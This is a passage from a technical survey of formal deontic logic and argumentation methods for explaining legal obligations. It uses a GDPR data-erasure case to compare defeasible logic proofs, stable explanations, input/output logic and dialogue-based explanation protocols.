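As before, *l* stands for "the company processes the data lawfully" and *e* for "the company erases the data", so ¬*e* means that the company keeps the data. The only fact is ¬*l*.

| Name | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness rule | ⇒ O*l* | The company must process the data lawfully |
| Keeping rule | *l* ⇒ O¬*e* | If it does, it must keep them |
| Erasure rule | ¬*l* ⇒ O*e* | If it does not, it must erase them |

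The derivation of the duty to erase has five steps:

1. The facts prove ¬*l*.
2. They also refute *l*, because its opposite is a fact.
3. By step 1, the erasure rule is applicable.
4. By step 2, the engine discards the keeping rule, which is the only rule against erasing.
5. The duty to erase, O*e*, follows.

The extracted proof contains only steps 1, 3 and 5. In words, it reads, "The company must erase the data, by the erasure rule, because it processed them unlawfully." This explains why erasing is obligatory, but it doesn't help the compliance officer who expected a duty to keep the data, because the proof omits the keeping rule and the reason it failed. The engine had that reason in step 4, so a program could print it on request.

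Unlike Åqvist's systems, this encoding gives no duty to keep the data. The keeping rule applies only if the processing actually was lawful, and a duty to process lawfully does not meet that condition, so the rule allows factual but not deontic detachment. If the encoder wrote O*l* as the condition instead, both rules about the data would apply, and without a priority between them the engine would derive neither duty. Something similar happens if the encoder enters the keeping rule as a constitutive rule, because in this logic, if *a* counts as *b* and *a* is obligatory, so is *b*. The logic therefore lets whoever writes each rule choose which kind of detachment it allows, rather than settling the old dispute over detachment.

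The proof also doesn't show that the company broke the lawfulness rule, because the erasure rule applies to unlawful processing whether or not anyone had a duty to avoid it. The encoder can include the breach in the proof by replacing the lawfulness and erasure rules with one rule, ⇒ O(*l* ⊗ *e*). The engine can then derive the duty to erase only after proving both that lawful processing was obligatory and that it did not happen. An auditor would probably prefer this version, but ⊗ also implies that erasing the data compensates for the breach, which a data protection authority might dispute.

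### Adding a tax rule

Suppose tax law requires the company to keep certain records, including some it processed unlawfully. In Ciabattoni and colleagues' account, which has no priorities, such a conflict left both erasing and keeping obligatory. Here the encoder can write *t* for "the data are tax records", add the tax rule *t* ⇒ O¬*e*, and make it superior to the erasure rule. The rule is a simplification, but the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to processing that a legal obligation requires.

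If the facts are now ¬*l* and *t*, the erasure rule is still applicable, but so is the tax rule. No rule for erasing beats the tax rule, so the engine refutes the duty to erase. The tax rule beats its only opponent, the erasure rule, so the engine proves the duty to keep the data. The extracted proof reads: "The company must keep the data, by the tax rule, because they are tax records."

Both the conclusion and its only factual premise have changed, and the explanation no longer includes the unlawful processing. Because the tax rule both supports the conclusion and defeats the erasure rule, the tree looks the same as it would if the erasure rule did not exist. A customer who has asked for erasure would reasonably suspect that the company had ignored the unlawful processing. The proof therefore needs one more line stating that the erasure rule also applied but the tax rule is superior to it.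 The engine had to establish this to derive the duty, so showing it requires no extra reasoning.

### Reasons that survive new facts

Suppose instead that nobody has entered anything about tax. The engine refutes *t* because no fact or rule supports it, discards the tax rule and derives the duty to erase. The proof is the same as before the tax rule existed. If the company erases the data and the bookkeeper later finds that they were tax records, the company will have followed a valid proof and destroyed records it had to keep.

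Governatori and colleagues define stable explanations to deal with this risk. They start from a fixed set of rules and priorities, and admit as input only facts that no rule could conclude. A consistent set of such facts is stable for a conclusion if the conclusion follows from it and continues to follow whatever further admissible facts anyone adds, as long as the whole set remains consistent. In the extended erasure case:

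| Known facts | Conclusion | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Processed unlawfully | Erase | No, "these are tax records" would overturn it |
| Processed unlawfully, not tax records | Erase | Yes |
| Tax records | Keep | Yes, however the company processed them |

Adding "not tax records" repairs the explanation because nobody can then consistently add "tax records", so the tax rule can never become applicable. Yet the extracted proof of the duty to erase is the same in the first two rows, because the added fact supports no step towards the conclusion. A search for minimal premises would therefore remove that fact. But it may be the most useful part of the explanation for someone about to delete a database, because it is the first thing to check.

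The admissible facts can include duties and permissions that come from elsewhere. Governatori and colleagues take an example from Australian law on spent convictions, which sets out when people may withhold information about an old conviction. One exclusion covers disclosure to bodies that another law requires or permits to collect information about people who work with children. Anyone applying the spent-convictions rules takes as given what that other law requires, although that is itself a legal question. The paper therefore also defines a weaker property, deontic stability, for conclusions that survive any added duties and permissions but may not survive other added facts. In the erasure case, "processed unlawfully" is deontically stable because only the fact that the data are tax records, and not an added duty, can trigger the tax rule.

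Even experts find it hard to judge stability by inspection. Governatori and colleagues list holding a credit licence as a stable reason for being permitted to engage in credit activities, but it is unstable under the rules they print. If the licence holder also had a duty to pay and did not pay, she counts as insolvent. Insolvency leads to a ban, the ban leads to a prohibition of credit activities, and no priority ranks the licence above that prohibition, so the permission fails. A later paper with the same title, *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023), uses a simpler version of the example that ranks the ban above the licence, and classifies the licence as an unstable reason.

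A stable explanation withstands new facts, but a new statute, a changed priority or an exception that the encoder overlooked can still overturn it. Completeness also makes explanations longer. The GDPR has other exceptions to erasure, such as those for freedom of expression and legal claims, and each one in the encoding may add another fact to rule out.

### The cost of checking stability

Computing all the conclusions of a theory and extracting a proof are both fast, but checking stability is not. Governatori and colleagues show that deciding whether a set of facts is stable is co-NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is unstable is NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that an explanation is unstable. Somebody proposes additional facts, and the engine quickly confirms that the conclusion no longer follows. Showing that an explanation is stable requires excluding every such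 counterexample, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Each open question can be true, false or unknown, so 20 open questions allow about 3.5 billion combinations.

The paper concludes that systems that interview a user to find out which facts would secure a legal result are generally not feasible without heuristics. But this describes the worst case. In the erasure case, once the unlawful processing is known, only the tax question is open, and running the engine with each answer settles the matter. Experiments would be needed to show whether encoded statutes are usually this easy or closer to the worst case, and neither paper on stability reports any.

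### Arguments and neighbourhoods

A proof of this kind is close to an argument that has been defended against counterarguments. Di Florio and colleagues make this connection exact for theories without strict rules or defeaters. They build an argument by chaining rules from the facts to a conclusion, and show that the conclusion is defeasibly provable if and only if an argument for it is justified, which roughly means that the argument can be defended against every attack. An explanation is then a minimal set of arguments that makes the argument for the conclusion acceptable.

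Moving to arguments also makes the definition of stability stricter. The 2022 definition requires only that the conclusion survives, even if it comes to depend on entirely different rules. The 2023 definition requires the same set of arguments to remain an explanation after any addition. This stricter test suits a company that has to defend the reasons it gave at the time, while the looser one is enough for a company that only wants to know whether it can safely act. The complexity results are the same for both.

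Arguments for obligations that arise from a breach need extra structure. *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, 2018) attaches to each argument the further arguments it presupposes. If the erasure case uses the ⊗ rule, an argument for the duty to erase must come with an argument that the processing was unlawful, and it is accepted only if attacks on both arguments can be countered. The framework also treats a defeater as a reason why something is not obligatory. "A lawsuit is pending, so the duty to erase does not apply" would then be an argument with its own conclusion, which the officer can read when she asks why a duty is missing.

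Di Florio and colleagues also give stable explanations a possible-worlds semantics, which partly answers Ciabattoni and colleagues' objection that argumentation-based methods lacked a comparable one. They use neighbourhood semantics, which assigns to each world a collection of sets of worlds, called its neighbourhood, whereas Åqvist's systems rank worlds. A statement is obligatory at a world if the set of worlds where it is true belongs to that world's neighbourhood. Each rule contributes to the neighbourhoods of the worlds where its conditions hold, provided that every opposing rule fails there. The construction requires that neither the rules nor the priorities form loops.

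A statement is meant to be provable exactly when it is obligatory at some world of some such model. This match makes sense only for statements that rules conclude, because facts are trivially provable and the company's unlawful processing would otherwise count as obligatory. The models fit this restriction, since they build their neighbourhoods from rules alone. This semantics has only weak permission, in which the opposite of a statement is permitted whenever the statement is not provable.

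In these models, Di Florio and colleagues describe a stable explanation as one whose conclusion is still justified when all possible facts hold. This condition is necessary for stability but not sufficient. Suppose a further rule requires the company to erase data once the tax retention period has expired, and this rule is superior to the tax rule. The company must then erase the data when only the unlawful processing is known, and also when all the facts hold (unlawful processing, tax records, expired period). But if the unlawfully processed data are tax records and the period is still running, the company must keep them. Checking only the case in which all the facts hold would miss this exception.

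## How are arguments for and against an obligation built and weighed?

A proof from a rule engine shows mainly the winning side's reasons, whereas formal argumentation sets out both sides. A program builds the arguments that the norms and facts allow, works out which ones undermine others, and selects those that can be accepted together. This gives a fuller answer, but the selection might have little to do with what follows from the norms. Checking this requires a logic that defines what follows independently of any arguments.

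### Input/output logic

One well-developed line of work uses input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leon van der Torre introduced in 2000. A norm in this logic is a pair (φ, ψ), read "given φ, it is obligatory that ψ". Norms are neither true nor false. The input is a set of facts, which trigger every norm whose condition follows from them. The output is what the triggered norms require, together with its logical consequences. The symbol ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds.

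The eight standard systems differ in which of three optional features they include. With reasoning by cases, if we know only that *p* or *q* holds, a duty follows if it would follow from each of them. With reusability, an obligation can trigger further norms, which amounts to deontic detachment. With throughput, the facts themselves count as output.

As before, *l* means that the company processes the data lawfully and *e* that it erases them. The erasure case then has the fact ¬*l* and three norms:

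- the lawfulness norm (⊤, *l*)
- the keeping norm (*l*, ¬*e*)
- the erasure norm (¬*l*, *e*)

In the system with reusability only, factual and deontic detachment clash as before, and the output contains both *e* and ¬*e*.

Makinson and van der Torre dealt with such clashes in 2001 by adding constraints, which are statements that the output must not contradict. The logic then uses maximal consistent families, which are sets of norms that are as large as possible without producing a contradiction. With no constraints, the erasure case has three families, each leaving out one norm. The duties to process lawfully, to keep and to erase each appear in at least one family, but none appears in all three.

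To find out what the company must do given its breach, the encoder enters ¬*l* a second time, as a constraint. The lawfulness norm now contradicts the constraint, which leaves one family, consisting of the keeping and erasure norms. Nothing triggers the keeping norm, so it has no effect, and the erasure norm requires the company to erase the data.

This treatment has drawbacks. The output no longer includes the duty to process lawfully, so an auditor who wants to cite that duty has to run the norms again without the breach. The treatment can also give the man who is going to murder his mother a duty to kill her, which the detached obligation of Ciabattoni and colleagues did not. This happens if the encoder writes the man's second norm as "if he kills her, he must kill her and do it gently" and enters the killing as both fact and constraint. The output then includes a duty to kill her, because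 it contains every logical consequence of what the norm requires.

### Two kinds of argument

*Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2022) points out that input/output logic does not explain its own results well. Its traditional proof system derives new norms from old ones. For example, it combines the lawfulness and keeping norms into (⊤, *l* ∧ ¬*e*), "the company must process the data lawfully and keep them", which nobody enacted. The families show that the lawfulness norm has dropped out, but not why.

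Their alternative is the Deontic Argumentation Calculus, a set of rules for building arguments. Every statement carries a label: ᶠ for a fact, ᵒ for an obligation and ᶜ for a constraint. An argument has its reasons to the left of an arrow and its conclusion to the right, and the norms among the reasons are always the original ones. There are two kinds:

- φᶠ, (φ, ψ) ⇒ ψᵒ gives reasons for an obligation.
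- φᶠ, (¬ψ)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(φ, ψ) gives reasons why a norm is inapplicable. Applying it would create an obligation that a constraint excludes.

Most of the reasoning uses five rules. In these rules, Γ and Γ′ stand for any further reasons and Δ stands for a conclusion. If nothing appears to the right of the arrow, the reasons contradict one another.

| Rule | Form | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment | φᶠ, (φ, ψ) ⇒ ψᵒ | A fact and the norm it triggers are reasons for an obligation |
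| Deontic detachment | from φᶠ, Γ ⇒ Δ to φᵒ, Γ ⇒ Δ | An obligation can replace a fact as the trigger of a norm |
| Constraint | from Γ ⇒ φᵒ to Γ, (¬φ)ᶜ ⇒ | Reasons for φ clash with a constraint that excludes φ |
| Inapplicability | from Γ, (φ, ψ) ⇒ to Γ ⇒ ¬(φ, ψ) | If reasons clash, the others count against applying a norm among them |
| Cut | from Γ ⇒ φ and φ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ to Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ | The conclusion of one argument can be a reason in another |

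Another rule lets ordinary logic operate on statements that share a label. Optional rules add the other features of input/output logic. Leaving out deontic detachment gives the systems without reusability.

In the erasure case, the argument for erasing takes a single use of detachment:

(¬*l*)ᶠ, (¬*l*, *e*) ⇒ *e*ᵒ

The argument for keeping the data takes four steps:

1. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, *l*) ⇒ *l*ᵒ, by detachment.
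2. *l*ᶠ, (*l*, ¬*e*) ⇒ (¬*e*)ᵒ, by detachment. The company can't use this as it stands, because *l* is not a fact.
3. *l*ᵒ, (*l*, ¬*e*) ⇒ (¬*e*)ᵒ, by deontic detachment from step 2.
4. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, *l*), (*l*, ¬*e*) ⇒ (¬*e*)ᵒ, by cut from steps 1 and 3.

The argument against the lawfulness norm begins in the same way:

1. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, *l*) ⇒ *l*ᵒ, by detachment.
2. ⊤ᶠ, (⊤, *l*), (¬*l*)ᶜ ⇒, by the constraint rule.
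3. ⊤ᶠ, (¬*l*)ᶜ ⇒ ¬(⊤, *l*), by the inapplicability rule.

Since ⊤ always holds, another cut removes it from the reasons. This means that anything the company must do now has to be consistent with the fact that it processed the data unlawfully, so the lawfulness norm can't serve as a reason for anything further.

### Attacks and extensions

An argument attacks another if it concludes that some norm is inapplicable and the other one uses that norm. Together, the arguments and attacks form an argumentation framework, a structure that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Seven arguments are enough to decide the erasure case:

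| Argument | Reasons | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | Fact ¬*l*, erasure norm | Must erase | None |
| Comply | Lawfulness norm | Must process lawfully | None |
| Keep | Lawfulness and keeping norms | Must keep | None |
| Breach | Constraint ¬*l* | Lawfulness norm inapplicable | Comply, Keep, No-erasure, No-keeping |
| No-erasure | Fact ¬*l*, lawfulness and keeping norms | Erasure norm inapplicable | Erase, No-keeping, No-lawfulness |
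| No-keeping | Fact ¬*l*, lawfulness and erasure norms | Keeping norm inapplicable | Keep, No-erasure, No-lawfulness |
| No-lawfulness | Fact ¬*l*, keeping and erasure norms | Lawfulness norm inapplicable | Comply, Keep, No-erasure, No-keeping |

The last three arguments exist because the norms conflict when all of them apply, so any two are a reason against the third. The calculus generates infinitely many other arguments, such as arguments for a duty to erase the data or paint the office. These don't change the result, because every argument against the erasure norm uses the lawfulness norm, and Breach attacks all of those arguments.

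Erase and Keep do not attack each other, although their conclusions are opposites. They would in an earlier system, described in Beirlaen and Straßer's *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* (2016), where arguments for opposite duties attack each other. In that system, a settled fact attacks any duty it makes impossible to fulfil, along with everything built on that duty. The system also gives the expected answer for the house with a dog and a warning sign. But unlike an attack on a norm, an attack on a conclusion shows only that somebody disagrees with it, not which reason fails.

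An extension is a set of arguments that can be accepted together under one of several criteria. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. The *grounded* extension is built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding those that the set defends, until nothing changes. In the erasure case, nothing attacks Breach, because it uses no norms. Breach attacks Comply, Keep, No-erasure and No-keeping. The only attacker of Erase is No-erasure, so Breach defends Erase, and it defends No-lawfulness in the same way. The next round adds nothing, so the grounded extension is Breach, Erase and No-lawfulness.

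A *stable* extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another but do attack every argument outside the set. Since nothing attacks Breach, every stable extension contains it and excludes the four arguments it attacks. None of the remaining arguments attacks Erase or No-lawfulness, so every stable extension must contain both. The only stable extension is therefore the grounded one.

Van Berkel and Straßer propose that an explanation show only a defensible set in which every argument helps to defend the one in question. Breach and Erase form such a set, and the compliance officer could read it like this: "You must erase the data because you processed them unlawfully. The case against erasing depends on the norm that you process data lawfully, and after the breach you can't use that norm to decide what to do next."

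But Erase and No-lawfulness also form such a set. The reply to the officer would then be that the lawfulness norm gives way because it conflicts with the keeping and erasure norms taken together. This explanation is valid but poor. The calculus also lets an argument include irrelevant facts among its reasons. A program would need a further test to choose between valid explanations, perhaps one like the minimality condition of Ciabattoni and colleagues.

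If the data are also tax records, a tax norm (*t*, ¬*e*) requires the company to keep them, and there are two stable extensions. One contains the argument for erasing the data and an argument that the tax norm is inapplicable. The other contains the argument for keeping the data and an argument that the erasure norm is inapplicable. The grounded extension contains no argument for either duty. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever some stable extension supports, while a sceptical one requires support in all of them. Choosing between the two norms would require priorities, which this calculus does not have. This also limits how it can treat one of van Berkel and Straßer's motivating examples, in which a driver may overtake on the left despite having to drive on the right, because the calculus can neither represent the permission nor rank it above the general rule.

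### Why the graph can be trusted to follow the logic

Van Berkel and Straßer prove that stable extensions correspond exactly to maximal consistent families of norms. The extension for a family consists of all the arguments that use only that family's norms, the facts and the constraints. The erasure case has one such family, which consists of the keeping and erasure norms. The arguments in the table that use no other norms are Breach, Erase and No-lawfulness.

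The proof also shows where the attacks come from. Suppose an argument uses a norm outside the family. Because the family is maximal, adding that norm would produce a contradiction. The constraint and inapplicability rules turn this contradiction into an argument against the norm. This new argument belongs to the extension, so the graph contains a reason for leaving out each norm that the logic excludes.

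The graph supports an obligation if and only if the logic derives it, for both credulous and sceptical reasoning. This matters because an explanation can be plausible and still have no connection with how the program reached its conclusion, as with GPT-3's remarks about neighbourliness in Chisholm's case.

Such a match is not automatic. Suppose a company must publish a report, must name its clients in any report it publishes, and must not name its clients. ASPIC+, a widely used framework for building arguments from rules, can represent these norms, but van Berkel and Straßer note that it accepts the duty to publish because no argument challenges that duty. In input/output logic with reusability, one of the three maximal families leaves out the publishing norm, so a sceptical reasoner does not accept the duty. Their calculus gives the same result because it contains an argument that the other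 two norms make the publishing norm inapplicable. An ASPIC+ graph would therefore explain a duty that the logic doesn't derive.

Many people would probably agree with ASPIC+'s conclusion that the company must publish. *Proof-Search for Normative and Doxastic Reasoning and Its Use in Logical Argumentation* (Van Berkel and Sabatini, 2026) shows that a small change to the calculus gives the same result. After the change, a norm is inapplicable only if its condition holds and the opposite of what it requires is already obligatory. The modified calculus matches a version of default logic, an older formalism for rules with exceptions. The matching theorem therefore guarantees that the graph is faithful to a chosen logic, but people still have to decide which logic to use.

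### An objection and one reply

Stable extensions are awkward for explanation because they assign a status to every argument in the framework, including those that nobody raised. In *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, van Berkel and Straßer (2024) therefore use the grounded extension and the *preferred* extension, for which researchers already had dialogue games. A preferred extension is a largest possible set of arguments that has no internal attacks and defends all its members.

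Preferred and stable extensions can differ. For example, a framework whose only argument attacks itself has an empty preferred extension and no stable extension. Van Berkel and Straßer prove that the two always coincide in frameworks built with their calculus.

They also prove that the grounded extension is fully built after two steps and contains exactly the arguments common to all stable extensions. An argument belongs to the grounded extension if and only if every objection to it has a reply that uses only facts and constraints. Nothing can attack such a reply, because it relies on no norms. An explanation based on the grounded extension therefore needs only an argument, the objections to it and one reply to each objection, which seems a manageable length for a reader.

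The result depends on an addition to the calculus, which lets an argument conclude that several norms are jointly inapplicable. In the tax variant, the facts alone show that the erasure and tax norms can't both apply:

(¬*l*)ᶠ, *t*ᶠ ⇒ ¬{(¬*l*, *e*), (*t*, ¬*e*)}

Without arguments of this form, one conflict can spread to unrelated norms. Suppose the company must also keep a log of its decisions. Since the erasure and tax norms contradict each other, the calculus can use them together to argue against the logging norm. Each of the two norms faces an attack based on the other, but neither attack is secure, so the grounded extension could not rule out this objection. The joint argument rules it out, so the duty to keep a log stands.

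### Accepting and rejecting arguments inside the proof

The methods described so far build the arguments first and then evaluate the graph. In *Defeasible Normative Reasoning*, Arieli, van Berkel and Straßer (2024) combine the two stages by giving each argument a status. A newly derived argument is "introduced". It becomes "accepted" if it has no attackers or if all of them have been rejected, and "rejected" if at least one attacker is accepted. In the erasure case, Breach is accepted immediately, No-erasure and Keep are rejected because Breach is accepted, and Erase is accepted once all its attackers have been rejected. A reader can follow the evaluation line by line, as in an ordinary proof.

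An argument derived from others normally takes the weakest status among them. An inapplicability argument is an exception because it can be sound even when it comes from a rejected argument. The reasons "apply both the erasure norm and the tax norm" contradict each other and should be rejected, but their contradiction justifies the conclusion that the two norms can't apply together. The status therefore returns to "introduced" at this step, unless the earlier argument was already accepted.

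Arieli and colleagues illustrate the system with Wilma, who has registered for two conferences and so has a duty to attend each. The conferences turn out to be on the same day and far apart. She has also promised her supervisor to attend at least one. The arguments for attending each conference stay at "introduced", which marks the conflict as open. The duty to attend one or the other is accepted in the proof because it rests on the promise.

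Whether Wilma must apply for funding depends on the system. Every stable extension contains a duty to apply, but the argument for it may depend on the first conference in one extension and on the second in the other. Arieli and colleagues deliberately reject a conclusion whose supporting argument differs between extensions, because they want accepted duties to be a firm basis for action. If the system allows reasoning by cases, there is a better argument. Wilma must attend one of the two conferences, and whichever it is, she must apply for funding. This argument relies on neither of the conflicting norms, and it is accepted in the proof.

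By the main theorem, three conditions are equivalent for any obligation: it has an accepted argument, it has an accepted argument in the grounded extension, and it follows from the norms that belong to every maximal consistent family. A reader therefore gets the same answer from an annotated proof, a graph or a list of norms.

### Finding the arguments

All of these methods assume that the relevant arguments are available. To accept Erase, a program has to find every attacker of Erase, so it must determine which arguments the calculus can and can't derive. Applying the rules in reverse is not enough, because the cut rule can introduce any intermediate statement, so the search may never end.

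Van Berkel and Sabatini replace this search with decomposition trees. To test an argument, the program picks one of its norms and splits the problem in two. One branch checks whether the norm's condition follows from the facts and the remaining norms. The other adds what the norm requires to the available statements and continues towards the conclusion. Each split uses up a norm, so the process must stop, leaving only questions of ordinary propositional logic. The argument is derivable if and only if there is a tree in which the answer to every question is yes.

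For the argument Keep, the program can begin with the keeping norm:

- Does its condition, *l*, follow from the lawfulness norm? Split the lawfulness norm.
  - Does its condition, ⊤, hold? Yes, always.
  - Given *l*, does *l* follow? Yes.
- With ¬*e* added to the obligations, does a duty to keep the data follow? Split the lawfulness norm here too.
  - Does its condition, ⊤, hold? Yes.
  - Given the obligations *l* and ¬*e*, does ¬*e* follow? Yes.

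All four answers are yes, so the argument is derivable. However, if the program splits the lawfulness norm first, it later has to show that *l* follows without any norm to support it, and the tree fails. When a tree fails, the program has to try the other orders before it can conclude that no argument exists. The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of norms. Van Berkel and Sabatini prove that the search ends, but they report no implementation or running times.

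The program uses the same trees to find attackers. An argument against a norm is derivable if and only if putting the norm back among the reasons yields an obligation that the constraints exclude. For Breach, the program puts back the lawfulness norm and finds in one split that it yields *l*, which the constraint ¬*l* excludes.

The paper also gives a test for whether an argument belongs to some stable extension. An argument passes if a tree succeeds and the requirements of the argument's norms are jointly consistent with the constraints. The test works for the erasure case but needs correcting for some other systems. With throughput, the facts also count as output, so the test must include them. One of the paper's examples has the fact *r*, a norm requiring *q* and a constraint against having both *q* and *r*. The test as stated accepts the argument for *q*, although the paper correctly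 shows that no stable extension contains it. With reasoning by cases, the test is too strict, because norms for alternative cases may require incompatible things without causing a conflict.

In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) attach the conditions for using a norm to each step of the proof. Their example is the Jewish norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing scripture, unless it is night. The proof records the exception alongside the conclusion, so nobody has to construct a separate attacking argument. They describe proof systems for input/output logic as being at a relatively early stage.

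### Does argumentation lack a semantics?

Ciabattoni and colleagues object that argumentation theory gives no truth conditions for normative statements. The graph does not specify when "the company ought to keep the data" is true or false, so there can be no countermodel. The neighbourhood semantics of Di Florio and colleagues meets this objection for defeasible logic. For the Deontic Argumentation Calculus, the reply has to rely on the matching theorem.

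As the objection says, norms in input/output logic have no truth values, by design. But the logic defines its output precisely, and the theorem carries this definition over to the graph. To show the officer that there is no duty to keep the data, we can give her the family that consists of the keeping and erasure norms. She can check that adding the lawfulness norm would contradict the constraint and that the breach triggers only the erasure norm. The company can then do everything this family requires by erasing the data, so no duty to keep them follows. This demonstration is about as short as the two-world countermodel in Åqvist's systems, and it also works for duties that nobody has argued for, such as a duty to paint the office green.

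Unlike the countermodel, Breach then identifies the lawfulness norm as the one that failed and gives the reason. This makes it the more useful answer for an officer who asks why she must erase the data despite the customer agreement.

The objection is still partly right. One family is enough to show that a duty doesn't hold in all of them, but showing that it holds in none requires checking every family, and ten separate pairs of conflicting norms produce 1,024 families. In Åqvist's systems, by contrast, one small countermodel is always enough, by Rozplokhas's result. The officer might also reject the constraint and insist that the company is still bound to process data lawfully. The graph can't be used to answer her, because the lawfulness norm was lost when the encoder entered the breach as a constraint. In the two-world model, the lawful world is still the better one, so she can see that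 the company has fallen short of it.

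## How can a dialogue explain one duty despite another?

The compliance officer wants to know why she must erase the data despite the customer agreement. An argumentation graph contains the answer, but it also contains many arguments she never thought of, and she can't use it to argue her own case. In 2024 van Berkel and Straßer turned the graph into a dialogue. She asks why one duty holds despite another and argues for the other duty, and the program must respond. Both sides' arguments come from their Deontic Argumentation Calculus, so neither side can use a reason that isn't based on the given norms, facts and constraints.

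### The rules of the exchange

The protocol allows four kinds of move: asserting a duty, asking why one duty holds despite another, asking what supports the other duty, and putting forward an argument. It also fixes how the dialogue begins:

1. The program asserts a duty (the claim).
2. The officer asks why this duty holds despite another one (the counter-claim).
3. The program gives an argument for the claim.
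4. The program asks the officer what the counter-claim rests on.

After that, both sides only put forward arguments, each against an earlier move by the other side. To counter an argument, a side must show that some of that argument's norms are inapplicable, and can't simply disagree with the conclusion. Neither side may use the same argument twice against the same move, and the program may reply only once to each of the officer's arguments.

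The protocol doesn't assume that either duty follows from the norms. A faulty program may open with a false claim, and the officer may appeal to a duty that doesn't exist. The dialogue is supposed to expose both mistakes.

Each move after the first responds to exactly one earlier move, so the dialogue forms a tree. A branch ends at a move that the other side has not answered.

### What counts as success

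A dialogue is successful if it meets four conditions:

1. The program defends the claim. It gives an argument for the duty and can meet every objection, including objections to its replies.
2. The officer shows that there is a conflict. She gives an argument for the counter-claim and demonstrates that the two arguments can't be accepted together.
3. The program defeats the counter-claim. It attacks her argument and can meet every objection to that attack.
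4. The program's answers are compatible with one another.

The program has the burden of proof for defending the claim and defeating the counter-claim. The officer has to prove the conflict. The program's answers count as compatible unless she shows otherwise, so she also has the burden of proof on compatibility.

Van Berkel and Straßer adopt the philosopher Ralph Johnson's idea that an argument has two tiers, the reasons and the replies to objections. Someone given only the reasons may not know whether anyone considered the obvious objection.

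The program can win both of its parts of the dialogue and still contradict itself. Suppose three norms require the company to erase the data, to keep them on its own servers, and to hand them over to an archive, and the company can do only one of these. The officer asks why she must erase the data despite the duty to hand them over. The program defends erasing by arguing that the erasure norm displaces the norm about the servers. It then attacks the duty to hand over the data by arguing that they have to stay on the servers. Each answer is defensible alone, but together they rely on two norms that the company can't both follow, and the officer can point this out.

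The printed rules need a small correction. One rule requires any argument directed at another argument to conclude that a norm is inapplicable. The officer's objection shows only that the program's reasons contradict one another. Read literally, this rule therefore forbids her objection, although another rule explicitly allows it.

A dialogue is *semi-successful* if the program defends the claim without being caught in a contradiction, but the officer can't show a conflict. This would happen if she asked why the company must erase the data despite its duty to keep a log of its decisions. The company can do both, so the two duties don't conflict. Every other dialogue is *unsuccessful*.

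### Why erase, despite the duty to keep?

Van Berkel and Straßer play out their dialogues on the Chisholm case, so these carry over directly to the erasure case. With the arguments named as before, the successful one goes like this:

1. The program asserts that the company must erase the data.
2. The officer asks why, despite the duty to keep them.
3. The program answers with Erase: the company processed the data unlawfully, and the erasure norm applies to unlawful processing.
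4. The program asks what the duty to keep rests on.
5. The officer answers with Keep: the company must process data lawfully, and lawfully processed data must stay.
6. She adds that the two arguments conflict, because the unlawful processing and the three norms together require the company both to erase and to keep the data.
7. She attacks Erase with No-erasure: if the lawfulness and keeping norms apply, the erasure norm can't.
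8. The program replies to No-erasure with Breach: what the company must do now has to be consistent with the unlawful processing, so the lawfulness norm is inapplicable.
9. The program also uses Breach against Keep, which depends on the same norm.

The officer has no further move, since nothing can attack Breach, and Erase and Breach are compatible. The dialogue is successful.

The program had to choose its arguments well. In step 9 it could have attacked Keep with No-keeping, which concludes that the keeping norm is inapplicable because the lawfulness and erasure norms apply. But No-keeping relies on the lawfulness norm, so the officer could herself have answered it with Breach. The program was allowed only one reply to Keep, so it would have lost, even though a different reply would have won.

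Other choices would only have made the dialogue longer. In step 8, the program could have replied with No-lawfulness, which gives up the lawfulness norm in favour of the other two. The officer could then have answered with No-keeping, and the program would have needed Breach anyway. Van Berkel and Straßer point out that, for any argument in the grounded extension, the program can go straight to a reply that nothing can attack.

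### Why keep, despite the duty to erase?

Now suppose that the program wrongly asserts that the company must keep the data, and a customer who has asked for erasure challenges it.

1. The program asserts the duty to keep the data.
2. The customer asks why, despite the duty to erase them.
3. The program answers with Keep.
4. It asks what the duty to erase rests on.
5. The customer answers with Erase.
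6. The customer shows that the two arguments conflict, for the same reason as before.
7. The customer attacks Keep with Breach, and the program has no reply.
8. The program attacks Erase with No-erasure.
9. The customer replies with Breach again, and the program has no reply to that either.

The program has neither defended its claim nor defeated the counter-claim, so the dialogue is unsuccessful. The customer has also learned that the claim was wrong because it relied on a norm the company can no longer use to decide what to do.

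### Two sets of rules about repetition

The protocol has two versions, one for preferred extensions and one for grounded extensions. In a preferred dialogue, the person asking may not repeat an argument within a branch of the defence of the claim or of the attack on the counter-claim. In a grounded dialogue, the program may not repeat an argument within a branch. The erasure case has only one extension, so both versions give the results above.

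Preferred and grounded dialogues end differently if the data are also tax records that the company must keep. The officer asks why she must erase the data despite the tax norm, and objects that the tax norm displaces the erasure norm. The program replies that the erasure norm displaces the tax norm. In a preferred dialogue, the officer can't repeat her objection, so the program wins. In a grounded dialogue, she can repeat it but the program can't repeat its reply, so the program loses.

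The opposite question, why she must keep the data despite the erasure norm, gives the same pair of results. Under the preferred rules, the program can therefore explain a duty to erase the data to one person and a duty to keep the data to another. Each explanation shows only that the duty is defensible. Someone about to delete records would need to know this, but couldn't learn it from the transcript of a successful dialogue. The grounded version is safer for this purpose, although here it explains neither duty.

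### What the correctness result guarantees

The formal guarantee concerns two parts of the dialogue, the defence of the claim and the attack on the counter-claim. Van Berkel and Straßer prove a result in each direction:

- If the program has the last word on every branch of such a part, and nobody has left out a possible move, the argument that opened it belongs to an extension of the relevant kind.
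- If an argument belongs to such an extension, the program has a way of defending it to the end.

The proof adapts earlier results about argumentation games. Together with the match between the graph and input/output logic, it shows that a program can successfully defend a duty only if the logic supports it. If the defence succeeds in a preferred dialogue, the duty follows from at least one maximal consistent family of norms. If it succeeds in a grounded dialogue, a single argument for the duty is acceptable whichever family we choose.

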